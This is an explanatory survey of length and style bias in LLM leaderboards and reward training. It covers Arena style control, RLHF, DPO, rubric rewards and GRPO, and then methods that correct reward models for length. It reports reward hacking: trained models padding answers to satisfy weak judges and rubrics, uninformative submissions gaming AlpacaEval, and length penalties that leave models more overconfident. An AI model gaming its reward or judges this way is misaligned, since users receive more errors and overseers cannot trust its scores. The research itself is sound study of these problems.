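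The leader stayed first, but Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These changes are only partly evidence of length bias, though people often cite them as such. Controlling for length alone moved Opus up two places, while controlling for formatting alone moved it up eight. A model's change in rank depends on the size of each coefficient and on how unusual the model's answers are, so a model that formats very little can rise even if the coefficient is small. The formatting terms will also have absorbed some of the effect of length when length wasn't in the regression.

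Style control changed the ranking on hard prompts as well as in casual conversation. On hard prompts, it moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie with ChatGPT-4o for first place, raised Opus from 14th to 7th, and lowered Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th.

Cutting off weak answers should help a model much less on Arena than on AlpacaEval. Arena estimates one length coefficient from everyone's votes, and one model's cut-off answers would hardly change it. The model would get the usual adjustment for short answers but lose nearly every vote on them. But a shared coefficient can't account for a model whose extra words are unusually useful or unusually empty.

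### Style control on the current leaderboard

Style control began as an optional view and became the default on Arena's text leaderboard during the first half of 2025. A copy of the table from early 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, still lists the ordinary rank first and the style-controlled rank second, with the preview of Grok-3 first in the ordinary ranking and third in the style-controlled one. In August 2025, Arena announced that its new leaderboard for models with web search would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit because style affected votes differently there, which implies that style control was already the default elsewhere. Arena has logged changes to its methods only since July 2025, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), and the log has no entry for the switch, so the switch probably happened earlier. In October 2026,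 LLM Reference, an independent site that tracks Arena's data, labelled the style-controlled text ranking the "default view".

The 2024 list of length, headers, bold text and lists remains the clearest public account of the features, and the changelog records no revision to it. Arena added two other terms in May 2026. Since March, the site had been turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Each new term accounts for one of these advantages, just as the length term accounts for the advantage of a longer answer.

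These two corrections are easier to defend than the one for length. An answer's position on the screen doesn't affect how good it is, so setting the effect of position to zero loses nothing. Length may be correlated with other qualities of an answer, so removing its effect could remove some of theirs too.

Readers can check how far style control moves today's models. Arena publishes the full history of its leaderboards as a dataset, which includes the text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. Someone who suspects that a model owes its place to long answers can compare its position in the two versions. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* also provides the code that fits the rankings, with a worked example of style control, so anyone ranking models from another set of votes can add the same terms.

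Correcting for length can easily change the order near the top of a ranking. On the November 2026 text leaderboard, 29 points separated first place from eleventh. If the 2024 coefficient still held, a model could gain that many points in an uncorrected ranking by writing answers about two thirds of a standard deviation longer than its rivals'. A 29-point error in the correction would move a model just as far.

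### When longer answers are better

Neither regression shows why longer answers win. Answer lengths were not assigned at random, so the length coefficient mixes voters' preference for long answers with the effects of other differences between long and short ones. LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes out its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer and may also make it more accurate. If voters reward the accuracy, the regression attributes some of that reward to length, and style control then removes it from the scores of models that explain their reasoning.

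The same thing can happen to Models A and B. In the regression, B's 400 extra words accounted for 0.8 in log-odds, and subtracting all of it changed B's lead of 0.4 to a deficit of 0.4. If only 37% of the 0.8 is bias, as in the padding-test example, the right amount to subtract is about 0.3, and B stays ahead by 0.1, or 18 points. A should rank first only if more than half of the length effect is bias. An owner who publishes both the corrected and uncorrected scores gives the two extremes, and a padding test can suggest where the right score falls between them.

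Length control can also correct too little. A model may write longer answers when it is uncertain, listing every possibility, so its longest answers are among its worst. Voters' preference for length will then partly offset the poor content. As a result, the regression will find only a small advantage for long answers and underestimate how much voters like length.

The length coefficient can be near zero even when every voter has a strong preference about length. If half the users prefer brevity and half prefer detail, as in the earlier example, their preferences cancel and the correction changes nothing.

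LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. In such a trial, the site would randomly show voters either a longer or a shorter version of an answer. Because the same model would have written both, any difference in votes would come from the change in the answer. The trial would still need shortened versions that left out only unnecessary words, just as padding tests need longer versions that add only unnecessary words.

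The correction also assumes that readers want to compare models at equal length, which Dubois and colleagues list among their limitations. People who use a model get answers of the length it normally writes. If a model is at its best in 150 words, its estimated score at the baseline's 360 or so describes answers it doesn't produce. The corrected score is more useful for judging how well a model uses its words than for predicting which model a particular person will prefer.

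### Features outside the correction

A length term corrects only for length, so models can still gain by pleasing raters in other ways. After newer models became noticeably more emotionally expressive, Arena investigated "sentiment control", which treats emotional tone as another feature of style. A ranking's owner can add a term like this only for a feature somebody has thought of and can measure. When a term removes the advantage of length, developers have more reason to look for a feature the ranking doesn't adjust for. The same problem arises in training, where it is called bias substitution.

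Each new term in the correction needs an argument that the feature it adjusts for shouldn't count, because many features of style can be part of a good answer. A recipe needs a numbered list, and a worried person may need a warm reply. LMSYS concedes that deciding what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation. Correcting for every visible difference between two answers would eventually remove most of what readers could reasonably prefer.

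Model judges can also favor their own answers. Dubois and colleagues had three judges score the same five models. Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave them 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave them 28.2%. All three judges still put the five models in the same order, so the preference for their own answers changed the scores more than the ranking. Shifts of that size would probably change the order in a larger set of closely matched models.

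Researchers have obtained high length-controlled scores by submitting the same uninformative text as the answer to every question. Correcting for length doesn't reveal this problem, because the correction relies on the judge's verdicts and adjusts only for the length of the answers. The owner of a ranking can catch it by entering a few useless models and checking that they finish last.

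## How training on ratings makes answers longer

A reward model can learn raters' preference for length from their votes, and RLHF can pass it on to a language model. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models and evaluation metrics both score generated text and are both prone to misleading correlations. But the preference for length can have a much larger effect in training than on a leaderboard, which only adds a length bonus to existing answers. Training changes the model to produce answers that score higher, and writing more is one of the easiest ways to raise the score.

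### How a small bonus adds up

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. If training fully succeeds, each possible answer to a prompt ends up with

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of starting probability × exp(reward/β) over all possible answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore doesn't settle on the one answer with the highest reward. It makes every answer more or less likely according to its reward, and a smaller β exaggerates the differences.

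Take an invented model whose answers to a prompt have normally distributed lengths, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 80. The reward model adds 0.001 per token, quality is unrelated to length, and β is 0.1. For answers of equal quality, training multiplies the starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(0.01 × length), so a 300-token answer gains a factor of about 2.7 over a 200-token one. Multiplying a normal distribution by an exponential leaves its width unchanged and raises its mean by

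0.001 × 80² / 0.1 = 64 tokens.

The average answer now has 264 tokens. Halving β to 0.05 doubles the increase to 128 tokens and brings the average to 328. Answers of more than 400 tokens make up 0.6% of the starting model's output, about 4.5% after training with β at 0.1, and 18% with β at 0.05.

The bias behind this growth would be hard to spot in the ratings. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an extra 100 tokens raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to only 52.5%. If raters compared pairs of answers from the starting model, the chosen answers would on average be at most about 6.4 tokens longer than the rejected ones. Dividing this 6.4-token gap by β gives the 64 tokens of growth. The same calculation works for other rewards if answers to the same prompt don't differ much in reward. When they do, the growth exceeds the gap divided by β.

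If raters ignored length but better answers happened to be longer, training on their ratings would still lengthen the model's answers, because it would make good answers more common. So growth in length doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to pad its answers.

### Three datasets

Researchers had noticed that RLHF makes answers longer, but they mostly dismissed it as a quirk of the training algorithm until Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined each step. They used three sets of preferences:

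- WebGPT has human verdicts on long answers to general questions.
- Stack has pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, ranked by users' upvotes.
- RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, with prompts designed to make one better than the other.

For each set, they trained a reward model and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that could already follow instructions.

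| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To get the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared the average reward within each group before and after training. If the model had learned to write better answers of the same length, rewards would have risen within the groups. On WebGPT they hardly rose, and 98% of the gain in reward came from a shift toward longer answers.

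That figure is less certain than it looks, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell into the same length groups. A stronger penalty on distance from the original model kept the lengths closer together, and the share of the gain at equal length was then 15%. Like length control on a leaderboard, the method also can't separate padding from useful detail.

In two of the published samples, the answers grew several times longer after training, but only the second clearly improved. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the original model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model wrote a long paragraph about discomfort, safety and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Asked which of four mixtures a magnet could separate, the original model picked paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly picked iron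 and aluminium nails, but also discussed each of the other options.

WebGPT's data had the smallest imbalance towards longer answers, yet its reward model had the strongest correlation with length and its answers grew the most, so how often raters preferred the longer answer is a poor guide to the effect of training. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward model separated the two answers in each pair, and found that it barely separated most of them. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where raters preferred the shorter one. They suggest that a reward model relies on length when it can't learn much else from the data. On WebGPT, the reward model correctly predicted only 61.5% of the verdicts it hadn't seen, about six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer.

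### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|.

An answer gets the full reward of 1 at the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, the researchers also took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. Model judges compared the results with the starting model's ordinary answers to 500 questions from each dataset. The table gives the win rate, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

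| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Trained on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did as well as the reward model on all three datasets, within the margin of error of about four points. The judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers had more tokens than those from the model trained on length, yet did worse. Training on length without the penalty for distance also produced longer answers on these two datasets, with lower win rates of 53% and 51%.

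Singhal and colleagues think the penalty discourages repetition and nonsense, which the starting model would rarely write, so the model has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. If so, a crude reward can improve content indirectly. A higher win rate after RLHF is weak evidence that the reward model learned anything about quality, since a formula that scored only length produced the same improvement.

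The formula behind the 64-token calculation predicts the direction of a change in length more reliably than its size. In their other runs, tripling the penalty should have cut the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT it fell further, from 130 tokens to 20, but on Stack it fell only from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, while these runs stopped after 150 to 200 steps and capped the length of answers.

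### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, making each chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It has the same ideal end point as RLHF. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

reward = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + β × ln Z,

and the last term cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt. The ratio of the probabilities can therefore stand in for a reward, and it can pick up the same preference for length.

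Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. In Anthropic's set of conversations, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything the raters had seen. Answers were longer when β was smaller.

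Dividing the gap by β shows how such small differences could double the length of answers. At β = 0.05, the smallest value that Park and colleagues tried, a gap of 3.9 tokens in the conversations predicts growth of 78 tokens, which would roughly double the average answer of about 78. For the summaries, a gap of 2.7 tokens predicts growth of 54, which would more than double them. The match is only rough, because the answers in the data didn't come from the model that Park and colleagues trained. But it suggests that training can double the length of answers even if nobody wants them to be that long.

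Singhal and colleagues also tried DPO on their three datasets, and answers grew less than they did with ordinary RLHF. They went from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack, and from 59 to 68 on RLCD, so answer length does not double on every dataset.

The training method, as well as the data, may make answers longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that the way DPO updates a model is sensitive to length. A corrected version of the method produced answers 10% to 40% shorter and performed better in the paper's tests.

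DPO may also partly explain why open models fell so many places when AlpacaEval controlled for length. When Park and colleagues wrote their paper, nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard had been trained with DPO.

### Checklists instead of preferences

A newer approach replaces the overall preference score with a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria written for each prompt. A model judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met, as a share of the total weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that answers still grew considerably longer, although explicit criteria might be expected to reward length less.

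Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, then graded the answers independently. Under the weak judge, answers became 4.1 times as long in medicine and 2.4 times as long in science. Under the stronger judge, they became 2.8 and 1.6 times as long.

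Some of the reward under the weak judge came from its mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge newly marked as met between checkpoints, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical mistake by the weak judge was to give full credit when an answer met only one half of a two-part criterion.

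A more accurate judge doesn't solve the problem if the checklist contains the wrong criteria. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as listing at least three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor. Only 8.6% went to criteria that penalize errors or other unwanted content. For example, a checklist might have ten equally weighted criteria, nine that require particular facts and one that forbids false statements. An answer that adds two of the missing facts and one false statement gains 0.2 and loses 0.1, so its reward still goes up.

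Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the medical run with the stronger judge. The share of "include this" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When answers to the same prompt were compared across stages of training, longer ones tended to meet more of the "include this" criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to how many "avoid this" criteria they met.

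The longer answers also made more incorrect claims. The share of claims that were wrong had almost no relationship with how many "include this" criteria an answer met, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. If 10% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and an answer with 50 has five. A reader who acts on any of those errors is worse off, even though the error rate is the same.

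When the panel compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 overall.

In the second comparison, however, the panel had instructions to rate conciseness and to mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong. It would probably have scored the long answers higher without those instructions. Its members agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as the stronger training judge did, so their ratings are a useful second opinion rather than a reliable standard.

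The conflict was milder on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. About 76% of the rubrics' weight rewards answers for what they include. The same trained model wrote answers 1.7 times as long as the original model's. The panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the original on about 57% of the prompts where a clear majority agreed. Yet the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to about 0.32, which a leaderboard based on that score would show as a large improvement.

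Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubrics and the longer answers as a correlation. They didn't change the balance of the criteria and retrain, and they ran each setup only once. The explanation fits the data well, but a direct test would add more criteria that penalise errors and padding, then check whether answer length grows more slowly.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving their final answer, and training can lengthen those steps too. Process reward models score each step rather than the whole answer. Wang and colleagues describe research in which these models gave higher scores to longer steps even when the logic was the same. They also report that models rewarded for accuracy and consistency can start to produce "stalling tokens", meaning repeated thoughts and pointless self-correction that look like careful reasoning.

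Reasoning can get longer even when the reward checks only whether the final answer is correct. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, cites a finding that GRPO artificially lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. The original version of GRPO divides the reward or penalty for an answer by its number of tokens. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so training discourages it less.

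Counting every token equally can cause a different problem. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a trillion-parameter reasoning model, reports that a calculation of this kind gave longer sequences more total credit. On easy questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt, its responses kept getting longer even though accuracy could not improve. The paper calls this "length inertia". It doesn't involve raters' preferences, so removing length bias from the ratings wouldn't prevent it.

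Longer reasoning takes more time and money, but it doesn't necessarily lengthen the final answer, which is usually what voters compare. There is little evidence on how closely the length of the reasoning and the length of the answer are connected. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no direct measurement of whether wordy reasoning leads to wordy code. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason about a set of principles produced 1.7 times as many tokens as one that received the principles in its prompt. Most of the trained model's tokens were in the reasoning, but its final answers were also longer. Some of the extra length was useful, because the model more often explained its refusals and suggested alternatives.

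Models can also learn to be long-winded from example answers, before any training on rewards. *Ministral 3* (2026), a paper on a family of models from the French company Mistral, reports adding long worked-out reasoning to the example answers for a chat model. This improved the model's scores in science and mathematics but also made it reflect and backtrack excessively, which the paper describes as unnatural in a general chatbot. A developer therefore can't assume that preference training is responsible when a new model writes more than its predecessor.

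### When answers don't grow

Rewards can also favour short answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. Training on that reward didn't make answers longer, probably because a brief refusal is often the most harmless response. They also removed pairs from the Stack data until preferred answers were, on balance, no longer than rejected ones. Answers then shrank from 203 tokens to 148, and judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. This is good evidence that the imbalance in the Stack data had made answers longer, though balancing worked less well on the other datasets.

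Rewards based on checking the final answer can make responses longer or shorter. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that median response length fell for two models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, during such training. One possible reason is that shorter responses are more likely to finish within the token limit, and a response cut off before its answer gets no reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) shows that the choice of reward can make responses shorter or longer in models that answer questions about sound. With plain GRPO, responses shrank almost to nothing because the model could earn the reward without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers rewarded the reasoning with a rubric and set no penalty for length, responses grew until training became unstable.

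Training doesn't exploit every bias in a judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in model judges. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but not the other two. Biases that had less to do with the task generally took longer to exploit. A bias towards long answers is probably one of the easier ones to exploit, since a model's answers to the same prompt already vary in length and training can favour the longer ones from the first step.

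A developer can check for the problem before training by sampling several answers to each prompt and measuring the correlation between length and reward, as Singhal and colleagues did with groups of eight. A positive correlation means answers will probably get longer. Reading some of the longest ones can help show whether the extra words are useful. This check would miss growth that comes from the algorithm, as in *Ring-Zero*, but the developer can catch that during training by tracking response length on questions the model already answers correctly.

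## Correcting the training reward for length

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers can correct the reward before training a language model on it. They can adjust the reward itself, the preference data, or the reward model's design and internal calculations. All of these can weaken the link between length and reward, but it is harder to avoid penalising useful detail or teaching the language model to exploit some other bias.

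### Changing the reward after it is calculated

The simplest remedy subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

corrected reward = reward − penalty × (number of tokens).

The developer doesn't have to retrain the reward model, but has to choose the penalty. In the earlier example with a bonus of 0.001 per token, an equal penalty would keep the average answer at 200 tokens, while a penalty of 0.002 would shorten it to 136. A small mistake in the penalty therefore has a large effect on answer length after training.

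In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate the correction from the rewards instead of choosing it in advance. They assume that each reward is the sum of an underlying reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias at 300 words, they average the rewards of answers of about that length. If that average is 2.0 and the average at 100 words is 1.5, the correction lowers the reward of a 300-word answer by half a point relative to that of a 100-word answer. Their preferred version fits a straight line to the rewards around each length, giving more weight to the nearest answers and less to outliers, so it can fit a length bonus that levels off as answers get longer. It calibrates 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor.

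Huang and colleagues tested this calibration on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Calibration raised the scores of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.02 points to a gain of 9.22, and more strongly biased models gained more. A plain penalty of 0.001 per character raised scores by 2.18 points on average, so calibration's more careful estimate added less than a point.

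The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If long answers are better, calibration also removes reward for quality, much as a regression can overcorrect a leaderboard.

Calibration can also create a length bias, because it pools answers to different questions. Suppose a simple question has answers of 100 and 200 words, both with a reward of 1, and a harder question has answers of 500 and 600 words, both with a reward of 3. Within each question, length doesn't affect the reward. But a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by about 0.47 per hundred words, and subtracting it leaves the shorter answer to each question 0.47 ahead. Training compares answers to the same question, so it would favour short ones.

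Lamparth, Fein and colleagues found this problem in practice in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They generated 64 answers to each question with a small Llama model, then selected the highest-scoring answer with each of five reward models. On AlpacaEval questions, calibration cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all the answers. Among answers to the same question, however, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three reward models that had mildly favoured long answers came to favour short ones. Calibration had little effect on quality. The answers chosen with it beat those chosen without it for two reward models, lost for two and roughly tied for one, with win rates always within two percentage points of 50%. Lamparth and colleagues didn't tune the strength of the calibration, though doing so might have helped.

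### Changing the data or the reward model

A developer can instead remove pairs from the preference data to balance it for length, as Singhal and colleagues did successfully with Stack. But this leaves the reward model with less data to learn from. On WebGPT, according to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of those experiments, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

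A design called ODIN keeps all the pairs but gives the reward model two output layers. Training pushes one to correlate with length and the other not to, while the two together learn to predict raters' preferences. The developer then discards the length output and trains the language model on the quality output.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object that both remedies treat every question alike, although the useful length varies. They keep the length output and add a third one, which reads only the question and decides how much length should count:

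reward = quality + weight(question) × length reward.

The three remedies were compared on WebGPT, using Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained on the uncorrected reward.

| Reward | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Average tokens after training | Wins and losses against uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 | – |
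| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 | 25% and 45% |
| Length output discarded | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 | 28% and 31% |
| Length weighted by question | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 | 37% and 28% |

Before this training, answers averaged 198 tokens. Balancing the data cut them to 125, a clear overcorrection. Discarding the length output did about as well as no correction. Lamparth and colleagues point out that Bu and colleagues compared the models at the same training step, whereas ODIN's developers had found an advantage when they compared answers of the same length.

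Weighting length by question gave the best result, beating the uncorrected reward while producing shorter answers. GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers may still have contributed, since among the three remedies, those with longer answers had higher win rates. Accuracy rose by only one point.

Bu and colleagues grouped the test pairs by how the preferred answer's length compared with the rejected answer's. On pairs where they judged that length mattered, the uncorrected reward model was wrong 19% of the time, the question-weighted one 30%, and the other two about 45%. But this grouping assumes that raters' preference for long answers on those pairs is legitimate. The method has the same problem, because if raters reward padding in explanations but not in factual answers, the third output can learn to reward padded explanations.

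### Removing a length direction

A reward model converts a question and answer into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and its last layer calculates the reward from that list. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove the part of the activation that represents length. They average the activations of verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the difference to a length of 1. For any answer with activation h, they then calculate

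corrected h = h − (p · h) p,

where p is the length direction and p · h measures how far h extends along it. The last layer calculates the reward from the corrected activation, so the reward model needs no retraining.

They tested the correction on school mathematics problems. A Llama model wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. Five reward models had to score the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the concise version of the correct solution and then the verbose version. The table gives their accuracy before and after the correction.

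| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The four newer reward models did worse when the correct answer was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the models' developers going too far in trying to eliminate a preference for long answers. The correction recovered most of the loss for three of the models and some of it for Skywork-Llama-8B.

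DeBERTa, an older model, fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, but it had already been guessing when the correct answer was concise. It had scored 83.7% because the long answer happened to be the correct one, and it would probably have done very badly if the long answer had been wrong. Fein and colleagues therefore count the fall as the removal of a bias. That is fair, but the corrected model still can't judge these problems, because correcting for length doesn't give a reward model an ability it lacked.

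On RewardBench 2, a broader test, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In the selection experiment with 64 answers per question, removing the length direction did better than calibration. It cut the average size of the correlation among answers to the same question from 0.10 to 0.04. The chosen answers beat the uncorrected choices for four of the five reward models, but won only 46.2% of the time for AllenAI's model. Average accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so an independent comparison with calibration would be useful.

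The method works only if a single direction captures most of the bias. That direction can also depend on the kind of question, and Fein and colleagues estimated a new one for AlpacaEval instead of reusing the one from mathematics. Agreement with users was harder to remove. The reward models preferred a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise get right. Removing an "agreement" direction also made them less likely to agree with users who were right.

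### Shorter answers and more confident mistakes

Even a correction that shortens answers can lead training to exploit a different bias, a problem called bias substitution. Lamparth and colleagues looked for it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per hundred tokens and trained four models at each setting with different random seeds, for a total of 12 runs of 600 steps each.

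The researchers then gave the trained models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options. For each TriviaQA question, the models also had to state the probability that their answer was right. In a separate test of sycophancy, the researchers challenged the models' answers and counted how often the models abandoned a correct one.

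| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

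With the strongest length penalty, answers were 34 tokens shorter than without one, and MMLU accuracy didn't fall. But TriviaQA accuracy dropped by 15 points while stated confidence rose by four. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because the model made more mistakes. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without a penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the harm.

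Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" lengthen an answer, and reward models already give lower scores to answers that contain them, so a model gets a higher reward by leaving them out. Fein and colleagues found that adding such a phrase to the correct answer reduced the accuracy of their five reward models by 23 percentage points on average, and by 27 for the one used in this experiment.

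The experiment doesn't fully establish that explanation. Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the trained models earned more reward by sounding confident, or whether they more often declined to answer. The strong penalty may have harmed free-form answers in some other way, although the steady MMLU score makes general damage less likely.

The harm is also clear only at the strongest penalty. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens. The penalty of 4 returned answers to roughly their original average length, and the drop in TriviaQA accuracy was within the margin of error. The penalty of 8 made answers much shorter than they were originally. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an excessive length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence about a penalty that only keeps answers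 from getting longer.

### Why a fixed test set can't identify a real fix

Developers usually check a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers, as RewardBench does. But training changes which answers the model writes, and the result depends on how length was related to other features in the starting model's answers. If those features are normally distributed, the KL-regularised optimum implies that removing a length bonus of g per token changes the average of any other feature by

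−g × (covariance of that feature with length)/β.

Suppose that, as before, answer lengths have a standard deviation of 80 tokens, g is 0.001 and β is 0.1. Suppose answers also contain three hedging phrases on average, with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with length. The covariance is then 0.5 × 80 × 2 = 80, so removing the length bonus lowers the average by 80 × 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.8 hedging phrases per answer, even though the reward for hedging itself hasn't changed. The same formula applies to quality, which falls if the starting model's longer answers tended to be better and rises if they tended to be worse.

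Lamparth and colleagues use this result to prove that a fixed test can't distinguish success from failure. Their reward is the sum of length, a second surface feature and quality, and the correction removes length. They apply the same correction to four starting models that differ only in their correlations. The table shows the changes for β = 1, with every feature measured in standard deviations.

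| Correlation of length with second feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in second feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but another feature shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers, their original rewards and their corrected rewards are the same in all four cases, so any score calculated from them must also be the same, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Adding questions or features to the test doesn't help, because the missing information is about the answers the model will write after training.

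Tests that only check which answer gets the higher reward also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the order of the answers unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving β, which doubled the growth in length in the earlier example. Corrections often change the spread of rewards, so they can alter how far training moves the model without affecting the reward's accuracy on these tests.

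Fixed tests still have some use despite the proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of selecting the best of several answers, and 0.61 with the outcome of training. A developer can reasonably use a fixed test to discard poor reward models, but not to conclude that a correction worked. There is also an exception if the test answers come from the starting model. The developer can then estimate the result of training by giving more weight to the answers that training would favour, though the estimate is unreliable if training leads to answers the starting model rarely wrote.

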